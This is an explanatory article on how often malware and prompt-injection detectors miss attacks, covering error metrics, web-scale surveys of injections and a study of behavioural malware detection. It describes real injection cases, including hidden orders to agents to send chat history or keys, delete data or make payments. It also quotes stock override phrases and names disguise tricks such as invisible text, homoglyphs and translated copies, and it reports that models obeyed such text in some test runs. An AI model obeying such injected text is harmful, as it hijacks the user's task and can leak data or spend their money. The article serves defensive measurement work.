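# False Negative Rates of Malware and Prompt-Injection Detectors on Real-World Content

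## What is a false negative rate, and why does it depend on where the attacks come from?

Malware is software written to damage a computer, spy on its owner or take it over. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody puts an instruction in text that a large language model (LLM) will read, so that the model follows it instead of its original task. Companies defend against both with detectors, which are programs that compute a score for each file or text and block whatever scores too high. Vendors sell detectors as scanners, classifiers, guardrails or guard models.

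A detector's false negative rate (FNR) is the fraction of attacks it misses. It depends on the detector's settings and on the attacks used to test it, so the same detector can have a very low FNR on one collection of attacks and a very high one on another.

### Malware detectors

Malware detectors come in three main kinds, and most commercial products combine them. A signature detector compares a file with a database of known malware, either by its hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents) or by characteristic sequences of bytes. It is rarely wrong about a file in the database, but it has no way to recognize new malware until an analyst finds it and writes an entry. Axelsson (2000), in *Base-Rate Fallacy*, noted that signature databases for computer intrusions also need frequent updates and that previously unknown intrusions are hard to detect.

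A static machine-learning detector scores a file without running it. Its developers train a model on a large set of labelled files, and the model learns which features are associated with malware, such as the system functions a program imports, the text embedded in it, and the statistics of its bytes. The detector can flag a file that nobody has catalogued if it resembles older malware. An attacker can hide many of the features the model relies on by compressing or encrypting the program.

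A behavioural detector monitors the program as it runs, in a sealed test environment or on the user's machine, and scores its actions, such as encrypting many documents or contacting an unknown server. Disguising the file does little against this, but malware that does nothing suspicious while being monitored can still pass. Signature, static and behavioural detectors therefore miss different attacks, which is one reason to expect the FNR to vary with the attacks in the sample.

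### Prompt-injection detectors

An LLM receives its instructions and the text it has to work on in one stream. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an application that summarises documents. The developer writes a fixed prompt asking for a summary, and the program appends the document to it. If the document ends with a sentence telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and print a certain word, the model may print the word.

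In a direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction. In an indirect injection, a third party hides it in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a product review, and the user may never see it. Jacob and colleagues focus on indirect injections because, they argue, people chatting with a model are unlikely to attack themselves. They also distinguish injections from jailbreaks, which try to get harmful output past a model's safety training and don't necessarily hijack an application.

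Indirect injection matters most for agents, meaning LLM systems that call tools (email search, a browser, a bank's interface) and act on the results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a detector screens the tool output before it enters the agent's context, the text on which the agent bases its next step. If the detector flags the output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human.

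*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), a paper on Meta's open-source toolkit for protecting agents, describes an attack on a travel-planning agent. The agent opens a review site where an attacker has hidden a comment in the page's code, instructing the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's address. If the detector flags the page, the agent never reads it. If the detector misses the attack, the agent may adopt the attacker's goal, and the user depends on any remaining safeguard. In Meta's toolkit, that is a second model that monitors the agent's reasoning for a change of purpose.

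Most prompt-injection detectors are small language models, often from Microsoft's DeBERTa family, that developers have fine-tuned on labelled attacks and benign texts to classify inputs. They have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, so they are fast and need little compute. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) points out that they also don't need the protected model to produce a response first. Many can process only 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so longer inputs have to be split or cut short.

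The main alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to classify whether a text contains an attack. Liu gave two judges the user's request and one tool output, and prompted them for a one-word answer. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word. This method requires a full run of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for every tool output.

Three small detectors appear often in the literature. ProtectAI v2, which the security company Protect AI released in 2024, is a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. Li, Liu and their co-authors first released PIGuard under the name InjecGuard. They added benign sentences full of suspicious-looking words to its training data so that such words alone would not trigger it. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in 2025, in a version labelled 86M and a faster one labelled 22M. Chennabasappa and colleagues narrowed its target to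 explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to disregard its instructions, wherever the text comes from. An injected request in ordinary words falls outside that target, but letting one through still counts as a miss on a test set.

The test sets that recur are these:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| deepset | Several hundred short prompts, labelled as injection or benign, from the German company deepset |
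| BIPIA | Emails, tables and code answers, with attack strings inserted at the start, middle or end |
| InjecAgent | Attacks on agents that use tools; Liu takes 62 attack instructions from it |
| AgentDojo | A simulated agent environment with office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and set places for injections |
| τ-bench | Simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline; it has no injections of its own, so Liu adds InjecAgent's |
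| NotInject | 339 benign texts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore"; it measures false alarms only |

### Scores, thresholds and rates

A detector's score usually lies between 0 and 1. It becomes a decision through a threshold: the system flags every item that scores at or above it. A default threshold is the one a detector ships with, often 0.5. A flagged attack is a true positive, and an attack that passes is a false negative, or miss. A flagged benign item is a false positive, or false alarm, and a benign item that passes is a true negative. From the counts of these outcomes come four quantities:

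- FNR = missed attacks / all attacks
- true positive rate (TPR) = caught attacks / all attacks, which equals 1 − FNR; other names are recall and, in medicine, sensitivity
- false positive rate (FPR) = flagged benign items / all benign items
- prevalence = attacks / all screened items

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) expresses the false negative rate (FNR) as Pr(¬A | I), the probability of no alarm when there is an intrusion, and the false positive rate (FPR) as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion.

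Changing a detector's threshold to lower one error rate tends to raise the other. A detector that flags everything has an FNR of zero, so an FNR quoted without the matching FPR is close to meaningless. Jacob and colleagues ran the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard on their own benchmark at several thresholds. At 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign items. To bring the FPR down to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, where it caught only 12.8% of attacks. The FNR therefore rose from 77% to 87% with no change in the attacks or the detector. Some attacks, called confident misses, are scored by the detector as almost certainly benign, and no sensible threshold would catch them.

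Researchers often want a single figure that does not depend on one threshold. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign item, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But it covers every FPR from 0 to 100%, and hardly anyone would run a detector at an FPR of 40%. A detector that scores 1% of benign items above every attack and the other 99% below every attack has an AUROC of 0.99, but it catches nothing at any FPR below 1%.

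For this reason many recent papers report TPR at 1% FPR, the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set so that the detector flags 1% of benign items. This measure and AUROC can rank detectors differently. On Meta's private English benchmark, Chennabasappa and colleagues measured nearly the same AUROC for the first Prompt Guard (0.987) and the 86M version of its successor (0.98), but at 1% FPR the old model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the new one 97.5%. On other data, Jacob and colleagues found that the first Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but caught fewer attacks at 1% FPR (12.8% against 20.4%).

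### When attacks are rare

Suppose a detector with an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 1% screens 1,000,000 items, 100 of which are attacks (a prevalence of 0.01%).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Benign items | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,069 | 989,931 | 1,000,000 |

Only 70 of the 10,069 alarms, about 0.7%, are real attacks, so an investigator would open about 140 harmless items for every attack. For half of the alarms to be real at the same FNR, the FPR would have to drop to about 0.007%.

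Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then applies the same reasoning to a small computer installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson admits that his numbers are guesses, but the same calculation works with other numbers. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that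 the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

When attacks are rare, even a poor detector can also score well on other measures. The detector in the table classifies 99.0% of all items correctly, but a program that flags nothing would classify 99.99% correctly. An item that passes the detector has a 1 in 33,000 chance of being an attack, but that chance would still be only about 1 in 9,900 if the detector missed all 100 attacks. In live traffic, nobody knows which attacks were missed, so the FNR is much harder to estimate than the number of false alarms.

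With agents, false alarms can make tasks fail as well as waste an analyst's time. Liu gives the example of a banking tool that returns a message confirming a new password. PIGuard scored this message 1.00, so a system that drops flagged outputs would fail the task even though nothing malicious had happened. The risk grows with the number of tools an agent calls. At an FPR of 1%, a task with 20 tool outputs has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Operators therefore have a reason to set thresholds high and accept more missed attacks.

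### The mix of attacks

Prevalence affects how likely an alarm is to be a real attack, but it doesn't change the FNR. If the million items held 10,000 attacks instead of 100, the same detector would catch 7,000 and miss 3,000. The FNR would still be 30%, while the share of alarms that were real attacks would rise from 0.7% to 41%. At a fixed threshold, the number of benign items doesn't affect the FNR, because the FNR is calculated only from attacks. This assumes that the extra attacks are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the original 100.

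Webb and Ting (2005) challenged that assumption in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warning against expecting stable performance when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* that the warning was too broad. When an infection spreads, more people fall ill, but the symptoms occur in the same proportions, so a test based on symptoms catches the same share of the sick. But they conceded the point about subclasses, using the example of mobile phone fraud. Different groups of fraudsters behave differently, so the TPR may change if one group grows faster than another. Malware and prompt injections look much more like the fraud case, since many unrelated people write them for different purposes.

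The same problem arises in medical testing. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity as stable for practical purposes, with a caveat about study populations. But *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* argues that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients examined, which doctors call the spectrum effect.

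For detectors, a short formula captures the effect. Divide the attacks into families, and write *w* for a family's share of all attacks. Each family contributes its share times its own miss rate, so

FNR = *w*₁ × FNR₁ + *w*₂ × FNR₂ + … , where the shares add up to 1.

A detector might miss 5% of one attack family and 90% of another. In a test set with 90% of attacks from the easy family and 10% from the hard one, the overall FNR is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%. If attackers in the wild (the content that real people, machines and agents encounter) use the two in a 20/80 mix, the FNR is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 90% = 73%. Every percentage point of attacks that moves from the easy family to the hard one adds 0.85 points to the FNR. A reader who knows the two family rates can calculate the FNR for any mix, which is impossible from the 13.5% alone.

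Real detectors show gaps between attack families as large as the one in this example. Liu compared detection rates across BIPIA's attack types, setting each detector's threshold to give a 1% FPR on BIPIA. A judge built on Qwen2.5-7B caught 61% of active code attacks and 1% of "task-relevant" attacks, which change how the model answers the user's question, for instance by making it reply in a coded alphabet. Sheltron, a small 2026 detector designed for agent inputs, caught 16% of the active code attacks and 87% of the task-relevant ones.

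Applying the formula to these rates shows that the better detector depends on the mix of attacks. With 80% code attacks and 20% task-relevant ones, the judge misses 51% and Sheltron about 70%. With the shares reversed, the judge misses 87% and Sheltron about 27%. Their miss rates are equal when code attacks are roughly two thirds of the total. Liu cautions that the judge's prompt asked about unwanted actions and that he did not try other wordings, so a different question might narrow the gap.

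Whoever builds a test set determines the share of each attack family, often without meaning to. All the injections in AgentDojo try to make the agent perform an action, so a family such as BIPIA's task-relevant attacks has a share of zero. An FNR measured on AgentDojo would be the same whether a detector caught all of those attacks or none. Such sampling bias is common in security research. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) had two reviewers check each of 30 papers from leading security conferences and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of them.

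Attackers can also change the mix on purpose. Once a detector reliably blocks one family of attacks, they have good reason to switch to a family it misses more often, so using the detector increases the harder family's share. Liu tested only fixed attacks from public benchmarks, so he treats his detection rates as upper bounds. The FNR would be higher against an attacker who knows the detector.

The mix of benign items also affects the FNR when a team sets the threshold to meet a target FPR. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's tests and 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. A team that wants a 1% FPR on such tool outputs must set a much higher threshold than for web pages, so it will miss more of the same attacks.

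## What prompt injections have been found in real web content?

Calculating a detector's overall FNR on the web requires measuring how common each attack family is there. Large-scale counts began to appear only in 2026.

### A search of 1.2 billion URLs

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count, based on an analysis of 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Most of the data came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers added pages found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

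They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and got 31,206 matches. They accepted matches in HTTP headers (technical fields that a server sends ahead of the page) by rule and checked the rest by hand. This left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, so about half of the matches were not injections.

About 9,700 of those pages came from Common Crawl, where they made up roughly one page in 124,000. At that prevalence, a detector with an FPR of 1% would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every page with an injection. But agents don't read pages at random, and prevalence varies by site. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common beyond the top 100,000. Job listings, web hosting and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular domains.

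The injections also tend to stay online for months. Of the affected pages with older copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already carried an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

Many of the 15,387 texts are copies of one another with a few words changed. After removing punctuation and replacing numbers with placeholders, Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts with a word overlap above 0.75 into 363 templates. The most common template accounts for 3,504 injections, and 54 templates cover 95% of all injections, while 144 appear only once. A detector that recognised only the 54 common templates would miss 5% of the injections but 85% of the templates.

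### What the injections are for

Two researchers labelled groups of similar texts by objective. A text could have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Objective | Injections | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| System disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Orders to print random text or repeat a word endlessly |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Bans on training on the page or collecting personal data from it |
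| AI bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | Requests to include a certain word, which exposes automated visitors |
| Generic override | 2,632 | 121 | "Ignore all previous instructions" with no clear further purpose |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Requests for praise, citations or good reviews |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 10 | Requests for system prompts, keys or other secrets |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must be in both categories, since one contains 1,864 hosts and the other 1,795. One of their data protection examples is an instruction to the model to return random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property. Site owners annoyed by scrapers therefore probably wrote much of the "offensive" material.

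The placement of the texts supports this reading. About 78% of the injections are in a site's own content and 20% are in content hosted on third-party platforms. Only 1.4% came through user interactions, which is how an outsider would plant an instruction on someone else's site. Attacks like the planted comment in Meta's travel-agent example are therefore rare in this collection.

Attempts at serious harm are rare too. The 13 exfiltration cases and the 157 injections in the disruption category with destructive commands, such as deleting a database or every file on a machine, make up about 1.1% of the total. A detector that missed all 170 of these but caught everything else would have an FNR of about 1.1% on the full collection and 100% on these 170.

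### Where the text sits, and whether an agent would read it

About 70% of the injections are in places that a browser never displays. HTTP headers contain 7,887, more than half of the total, mostly in made-up fields called X-AI (6,535) and X-LLM (1,022). Another 1,996 are in structured data, the machine-readable records that sites publish for search engines. Code comments contain 675, and page metadata contains 221.

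The remaining 4,608 are in ordinary page elements. Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in a browser in January 2026 and found 2,703 injections hidden from view, for example in tiny type or in text the same colour as the background. Another 1,583 had disappeared since the crawl, and the researchers classed only 236 as visible.

Whether such text reaches an agent depends on how the agent's software prepares the page. A program that extracts only the readable text drops the headers, which contain half of this collection. It usually keeps white text on a white background, because it ignores colour. A tool that passes on the server's full response keeps everything. Two agents visiting the same sites could therefore receive quite different mixes of attacks.

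### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work by sampling 100 distinct ones and asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the raw server response, and a structured snapshot of the page as the browser rendered it. The researchers read the outputs of all 5,200 runs.

The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of the plain-text runs, 1.1% of the HTML and snapshot runs, and 0.2% of the raw-response runs. On plain text, models with up to 8 billion parameters followed it most often, in 8.0% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that markup helps a model detect that the instruction was hidden, while in plain text the instruction looks like part of the article.

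Failed runs seem to explain only a small part of the low rates on HTML and raw responses. Pages exceeded the model's capacity in 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw runs, but excluding these failures raises the two rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%. Snapshots seldom failed (3.5%) and still had a low rate, so page structure does seem to help.

The output of the two closed-source models also mentioned the injection in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the smallest models. In six runs, the output mentioned the injection but the model still followed it.

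These rates apply to one task, summarising a page, and the models had no tools. A real agent might do better because its developers have added safeguards, or worse because its task is longer and gives it more chances to go wrong. The experiment also sampled evenly from distinct texts, most of them crude, so it doesn't show how well a carefully written injection would work.

### Google's scans of Common Crawl

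Google used the same archive for *AI Threats in the Wild* (April 2026). Its researchers first searched for popular signatures, such as "if you are an AI". This returned mostly research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them, so Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each match and whether the text belonged to the surrounding document or looked out of place. Finally, people reviewed the results.

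The researchers sorted what remained into pranks, helpful guidance, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, and two malicious categories, exfiltration and destruction. Google's post shows its examples as images, and SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* (2026) describes several of them. These include a prank instruction to tweet like a bird, exfiltration prompts with instructions to send IP addresses and credentials to an email address, and a deterrent that lures agents to a page that never finishes loading.

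Repeated scans of different snapshots showed a 32% rise in the malicious categories between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the counts are near the low end, ordinary variation between snapshots could explain the rise.

Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. Owners of sites that forbid crawling may be especially likely to write notices against AI scrapers, so even that harmless category could be larger than it appears in the crawl.

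Google found few advanced attacks. It saw little use of the exfiltration prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

### Cases from Unit 42 and Forcepoint

Security companies tend to publish the worst cases they find. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, draws on the company's telemetry. Its main case is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 injections, all meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page.

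That page contained many disguised copies of the instruction. Some had a font size of zero or were positioned far off screen. Others used Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones, had invisible characters between letters, were split across several page elements, or were translated into French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. A script decoded and inserted one version after the page loaded, so a scanner reading the original source would not find it in plain text. Unit 42 called this the first reported attack of its kind in the wild, but knew of no confirmed success against a working ad checker.

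Of twelve further cases, four are attempts to make an agent spend money through a subscription, a donation, a purchase of running shoes, and a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Two contain commands to destroy data. The rest include a fake betting site presented as the only trusted source, a personal page with instructions for hiring software to rate its owner "extremely qualified", and a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

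*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026) reports ten cases from Forcepoint, another security company. Forcepoint's system searched for four trigger phrases, variants of "ignore previous instructions" and "if you are a large language model". The cases include a request for an API key in a comment, a command to delete what seems to be a backup folder, and a donation request in a page's metadata. Like Google's researchers, Sewani found that the trigger phrases also match security articles that quote them, and that only context distinguishes an attack from a quotation.

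These collections overlap, so they aren't independent samples. The $5,000 PayPal page is in both companies' lists, and the cabbage request is in both Unit 42's cases and the examples that Khodayari and colleagues print.

### What each source counts as an injection

The sources disagree about what counts as an attack. Sewani lists hidden text that says the copyright owner forbids answers about the page and asks the model to write a poem about corn instead. He calls this sophisticated authority impersonation and a denial-of-service attack. Under Google's scheme it would probably be a prank or a deterrent, and Unit 42 rates benign anti-scraping as low severity. Sewani also lists a comment labelled "AI funnies". He suggests that the label gives the author cover if somebody reviews the code, though it may simply be a joke.

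Unit 42 and Google similarly disagree about injections that order an agent to delete files. Unit 42 grades severity by the harm an injection would do if it worked, so it rates a one-line order to delete a database as critical. Google thinks such simple commands are unlikely to succeed and compares them to the pranks. Unit 42's scale is sensible for an operator whose agent can run commands, but Google's view seems more useful for estimating how many competent attackers there are.

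The measured mix of intents and delivery methods also depends on the source. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of attacker intents in Unit 42's telemetry, while destructive commands make up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' injections. Visible plain text accounts for 37.8% of delivery methods in Unit 42's data, but 1.5% of injections (236 of 15,387) in Khodayari and colleagues' larger study. Different definitions probably explain part of this gap. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden if it was outside the part of the page first shown on screen. Unit 42 classed two injections in page footers as visible, although a reader would often have to scroll down to see them.

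A wider definition can also inflate a count. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* (2026) describes how the research group Signals Corps searched 217 million server responses from a later Common Crawl snapshot. The group counted nearly 8,000 sites that sent headers explicitly addressed to AI systems, about five times as many as the 1,640 hosts with header injections in the larger study. But only some of those headers were attempts to manipulate an AI system, such as a request to answer "meow".

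Some text addressed to an AI is well meant. Unit 42's own article opens by telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, a 2026 study of hidden text on GitHub, separates attacks from the hidden instructions that software projects use to coordinate their own agents. Whether flagging such text is a false alarm or a correct detection depends on the definition of injection, so a report of an FNR for web content must specify which texts the evaluator counted as attacks.

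### Text outside the crawls

Prompt injections appear to be far more common where the author knows that an AI will read the text and has something to gain. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 résumés. That is more than 1,000 times the rate for pages in Common Crawl, although the two studies used different search methods. The larger web study found only 48 injections that promote a job candidate.

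The same article mentions 18 academic manuscripts with hidden instructions to reviewers, and 31 companies that Microsoft caught using "Summarize with AI" buttons to add themselves to assistants' memories. Attackers can also put instructions in agent skills, the downloadable packages that extend an agent. A low rate on ordinary web pages is weak evidence of a low rate in any of these places.

Security companies also repeatedly report payment fraud, which is not among Khodayari and colleagues' categories. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

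### Are real injections easy to detect?

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they collected contain explicit instructions for the model to abandon its task, and 43% also use jailbreak language. They recommend that defenders start with these patterns. Detectors such as Prompt Guard 2 look for this kind of explicit instruction. Google saw little sophistication, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani thinks that shared templates point to organised tooling. However, people also copy jokes and notices from each other's websites, and Khodayari and colleagues saw no evidence of coordination.

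These researchers found the injections by searching for stock phrases, so they would miss instructions in ordinary words, such as a request on a product page to send the order to a different address. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count a lower bound. They add that their method may miss disguised or non-English text and cannot read text in images. A site could also, they note, show an injection only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page.

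The crude cases show that many people write injections without trying to evade a detector, and a detector that missed them would be a poor one. The military-glasses page shows that at least one scammer already puts in more effort. The published collections don't show how many others do, so they are compatible with very different FNRs. With the miss rates from the earlier example, 5% for an easy family (here, stock phrases) and 90% for a hard one (ordinary words), the FNR in the wild is about 5% if the searches found nearly everything, and 47.5% if they missed an equal number of reworded injections.

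## How much more malware do detectors miss on real machines than in laboratory tests?

Antivirus companies record how programs behave on their customers' computers, and malware researchers can sometimes use these records to test detectors. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three behavioural detectors on one such set of records. At an FPR of 1%, the best design missed 5% of malware in a laboratory test and about 83% on users' machines. Training it on records from users' machines lowered the FNR to about 50%.

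### From the sandbox to users' machines

A behavioural detector scores a trace, a record of a program's actions, such as creating files or starting other programs. Researchers usually get traces from a sealed test environment called a sandbox. A sandbox run takes too long for a product that has to decide while the user waits, so the product scores the trace from the user's own machine.

The antivirus company's records cover Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. They contain about a million traces from 25,000 benign programs and 900 malicious ones. The company's earlier checks could not tell whether these programs were malicious, so the malicious ones ran and infected real machines.

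For comparison, Kaya and colleagues collected sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from roughly the same period. They got the traces from two commercial sandboxes through VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus engines. They kept only the types of action that all the sources record. They trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones, which left about 400 malicious programs in the test on users' machines.

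The three detectors follow published designs. The simplest counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace, and the other two are neural networks that process the trace as text. The simplest design did best on users' machines, with these results at an FPR of 1%:

| Training traces | Test traces | TPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sandbox | First sandbox | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| First sandbox | Second sandbox | 70.4% | 29.6% |
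| First sandbox | Users' machines | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Both sandboxes | Users' machines | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49.5% | 50.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. Kaya and colleagues trained many versions of each detector and averaged the results of the 20 that did best on the test set, because they had too little malware from users' machines to set some aside for choosing between versions. When they instead chose versions by their results in the first sandbox, as a developer with only one sandbox would have to, the TPR on users' machines fell from 16.7% to 11.2%.

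### Earlier filters remove the easy malware

Antivirus products usually run several detectors in sequence. Blocklists and signatures come first, then static machine-learning detectors, and each stage passes on only the files it can't classify. A behavioural detector at the end therefore receives the malware that the earlier stages missed, while a public malware collection also contains plenty that a signature would catch.

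Kaya and colleagues measured this effect by changing the mix of malware in the sandbox test. The clearest difference was in the share of "generic" malware, which their labelling tool could not assign to any known family, at 4.8% of the malware in the sandbox test and 23.8% on users' machines. In the sandbox, the detector caught 95.6% of the malware from named families but only 38.4% of the generic malware.

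Weighting these two rates by the shares found on users' machines gives a TPR of about 82%, compared with the 93.2% these versions of the detector scored on the original mix. The shares of the named families also differ, and when Kaya and colleagues matched the shares of all the families to those on users' machines, the TPR fell to 63.2%. The FNR in the sandbox therefore rose from about 7% to 37% with the same detector and the same kind of traces.

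The filters also leave in the benign programs that look most like malware. Almost 8% of the benign programs in the test on users' machines came from Microsoft, nearly all of them updates to its antivirus program, Windows Defender. These updates make sensitive changes to the system, and the detector trained on users' machines scored them about two and a half times as high as the average benign program. If they were the only benign programs in the test, the detector's AUROC would fall from 0.875 to 0.626. At a fixed FPR, benign programs like these also make the detector miss more attacks.

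A whole product can have a much lower FNR than its last stage because earlier stages can catch malware first. The product's FNR is the share of malware that passes the earlier stages multiplied by the share of the remainder that the last stage misses. In a hypothetical example from Kaya and colleagues, the earlier stages miss 5% and the behavioural detector misses 20% of the rest, so the product misses 1%. With the same earlier stages, the product would miss 2.4% using their best detector trained on data from users' machines, which had a measured FNR of 48%, and about 3.9% using their best sandbox-trained detector.

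### The same program behaves differently on different machines

The change in the mix of malware families explains only part of the fall. With the families matched, the sandbox-trained detector caught 63.2% of malware in the sandbox and 16.7% on users' machines. Matching families doesn't match individual programs, so some of the remaining gap may come from programs that are harder to detect within each family. But Kaya and colleagues also found large differences in behaviour.

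On users' machines, the launcher for the game platform Roblox, a harmless program, either downloads a long list of game files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it only downloaded files, and in the other it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. Neither sandbox recorded a game starting, so a detector trained on those traces has no example of that behaviour.

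The researchers measured such differences by how well one trace helps to compress another. The resulting distance is near 0 for similar traces and near 1 for unrelated ones. For programs from the browser company Opera, the average distance was 0.05 between traces from the first sandbox and 0.69 between traces from different users' machines. For the ransomware WannaCry, the figures were 0.16 and 0.44.

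Sandboxes also give a detector misleading clues. The first sandbox appears to have had the Chinese browser Sogou Explorer installed, and some malware there attached its code to the browser. Sogou appeared in the traces of 9% of that sandbox's training programs, all of them malicious. On users' machines, it appeared in the traces of 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Learning to associate Sogou with malware therefore helps a detector only in that sandbox. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 clues of this kind.

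Malware that tries to avoid analysis causes a similar problem. Some malicious programs stop early if they detect a sandbox, which leaves a very short trace. The detector therefore learned to treat short traces as suspicious, but on users' machines very short traces were no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. About a fifth of the traces from users' machines had fewer than ten actions. On these, the sandbox-trained detector caught 15% of malware, compared with 20% overall.

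Training a detector on data from users' machines removes the sandbox clues, but a program's behaviour still varies from one machine to the next. A botnet program, for instance, carries out whatever commands its operator sends. The detector can therefore give the same malicious program a high score on one machine and a low score on another.

### What the fixes gained

Kaya and colleagues tried a separate remedy for each cause. For the sandbox-trained detector, they first changed the training set so that each malware family had the same share as on users' machines. This raised the TPR from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving all families equal shares instead, a standard technique in machine learning, lowered it to 15.9%, probably because there were hundreds of families and many family labels were unreliable.

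The second remedy was invariant learning, which trains the detector to represent traces of the same program similarly even when they come from different environments. It raised the sandbox-trained detector's TPR further, to 21.6%.

The third remedy dealt with unreliable labels in the data from users' machines. The training labels came from antivirus votes, and 6 of the 19 Roblox programs in the training set were labelled as malware because more than five engines had flagged them. None of the 29 Roblox programs in the test set was. Kaya and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with a number that rises with the votes:

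label = (engines that flagged the file / 20)^0.75, with a maximum of 1

A program flagged by six engines gets a label of about 0.41 instead of 1, so the detector is less likely to learn to classify Roblox as malware. These labels raised the true positive rate of the simplest detector from 49.5% to 50.6%, and that of one neural network from 43.5% to 49.2%. Adding invariant learning raised the simplest detector's rate to 51.8%.

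The test had about 400 malicious programs, so a TPR near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points either way. The fall from 95% is far too large to be due to chance. Comparing two detectors on the same programs is more precise, but a gain of 1 or 2 points is still weak evidence that one detector is better.

Letting the detector refuse to judge unfamiliar traces didn't help much either. When it withheld a verdict on about two thirds of the malware and nearly half of the benign programs from users' machines, it caught 25.6% of the remaining malware. Training on more data from users' machines helped. In one experiment, it raised the TPR from 35% with a quarter of the data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. An antivirus company has far more data, so it could probably beat these figures, but Kaya and colleagues doubt that data alone would close the gap.

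The records come from one company's customers and are eight years old, so the exact rates may not apply to other products or to current malware. The detectors also scored complete traces, which exist only after the program has finished. To stop ransomware before it encrypts a user's files, a detector has to decide from a partial trace, so it would probably miss more malware.

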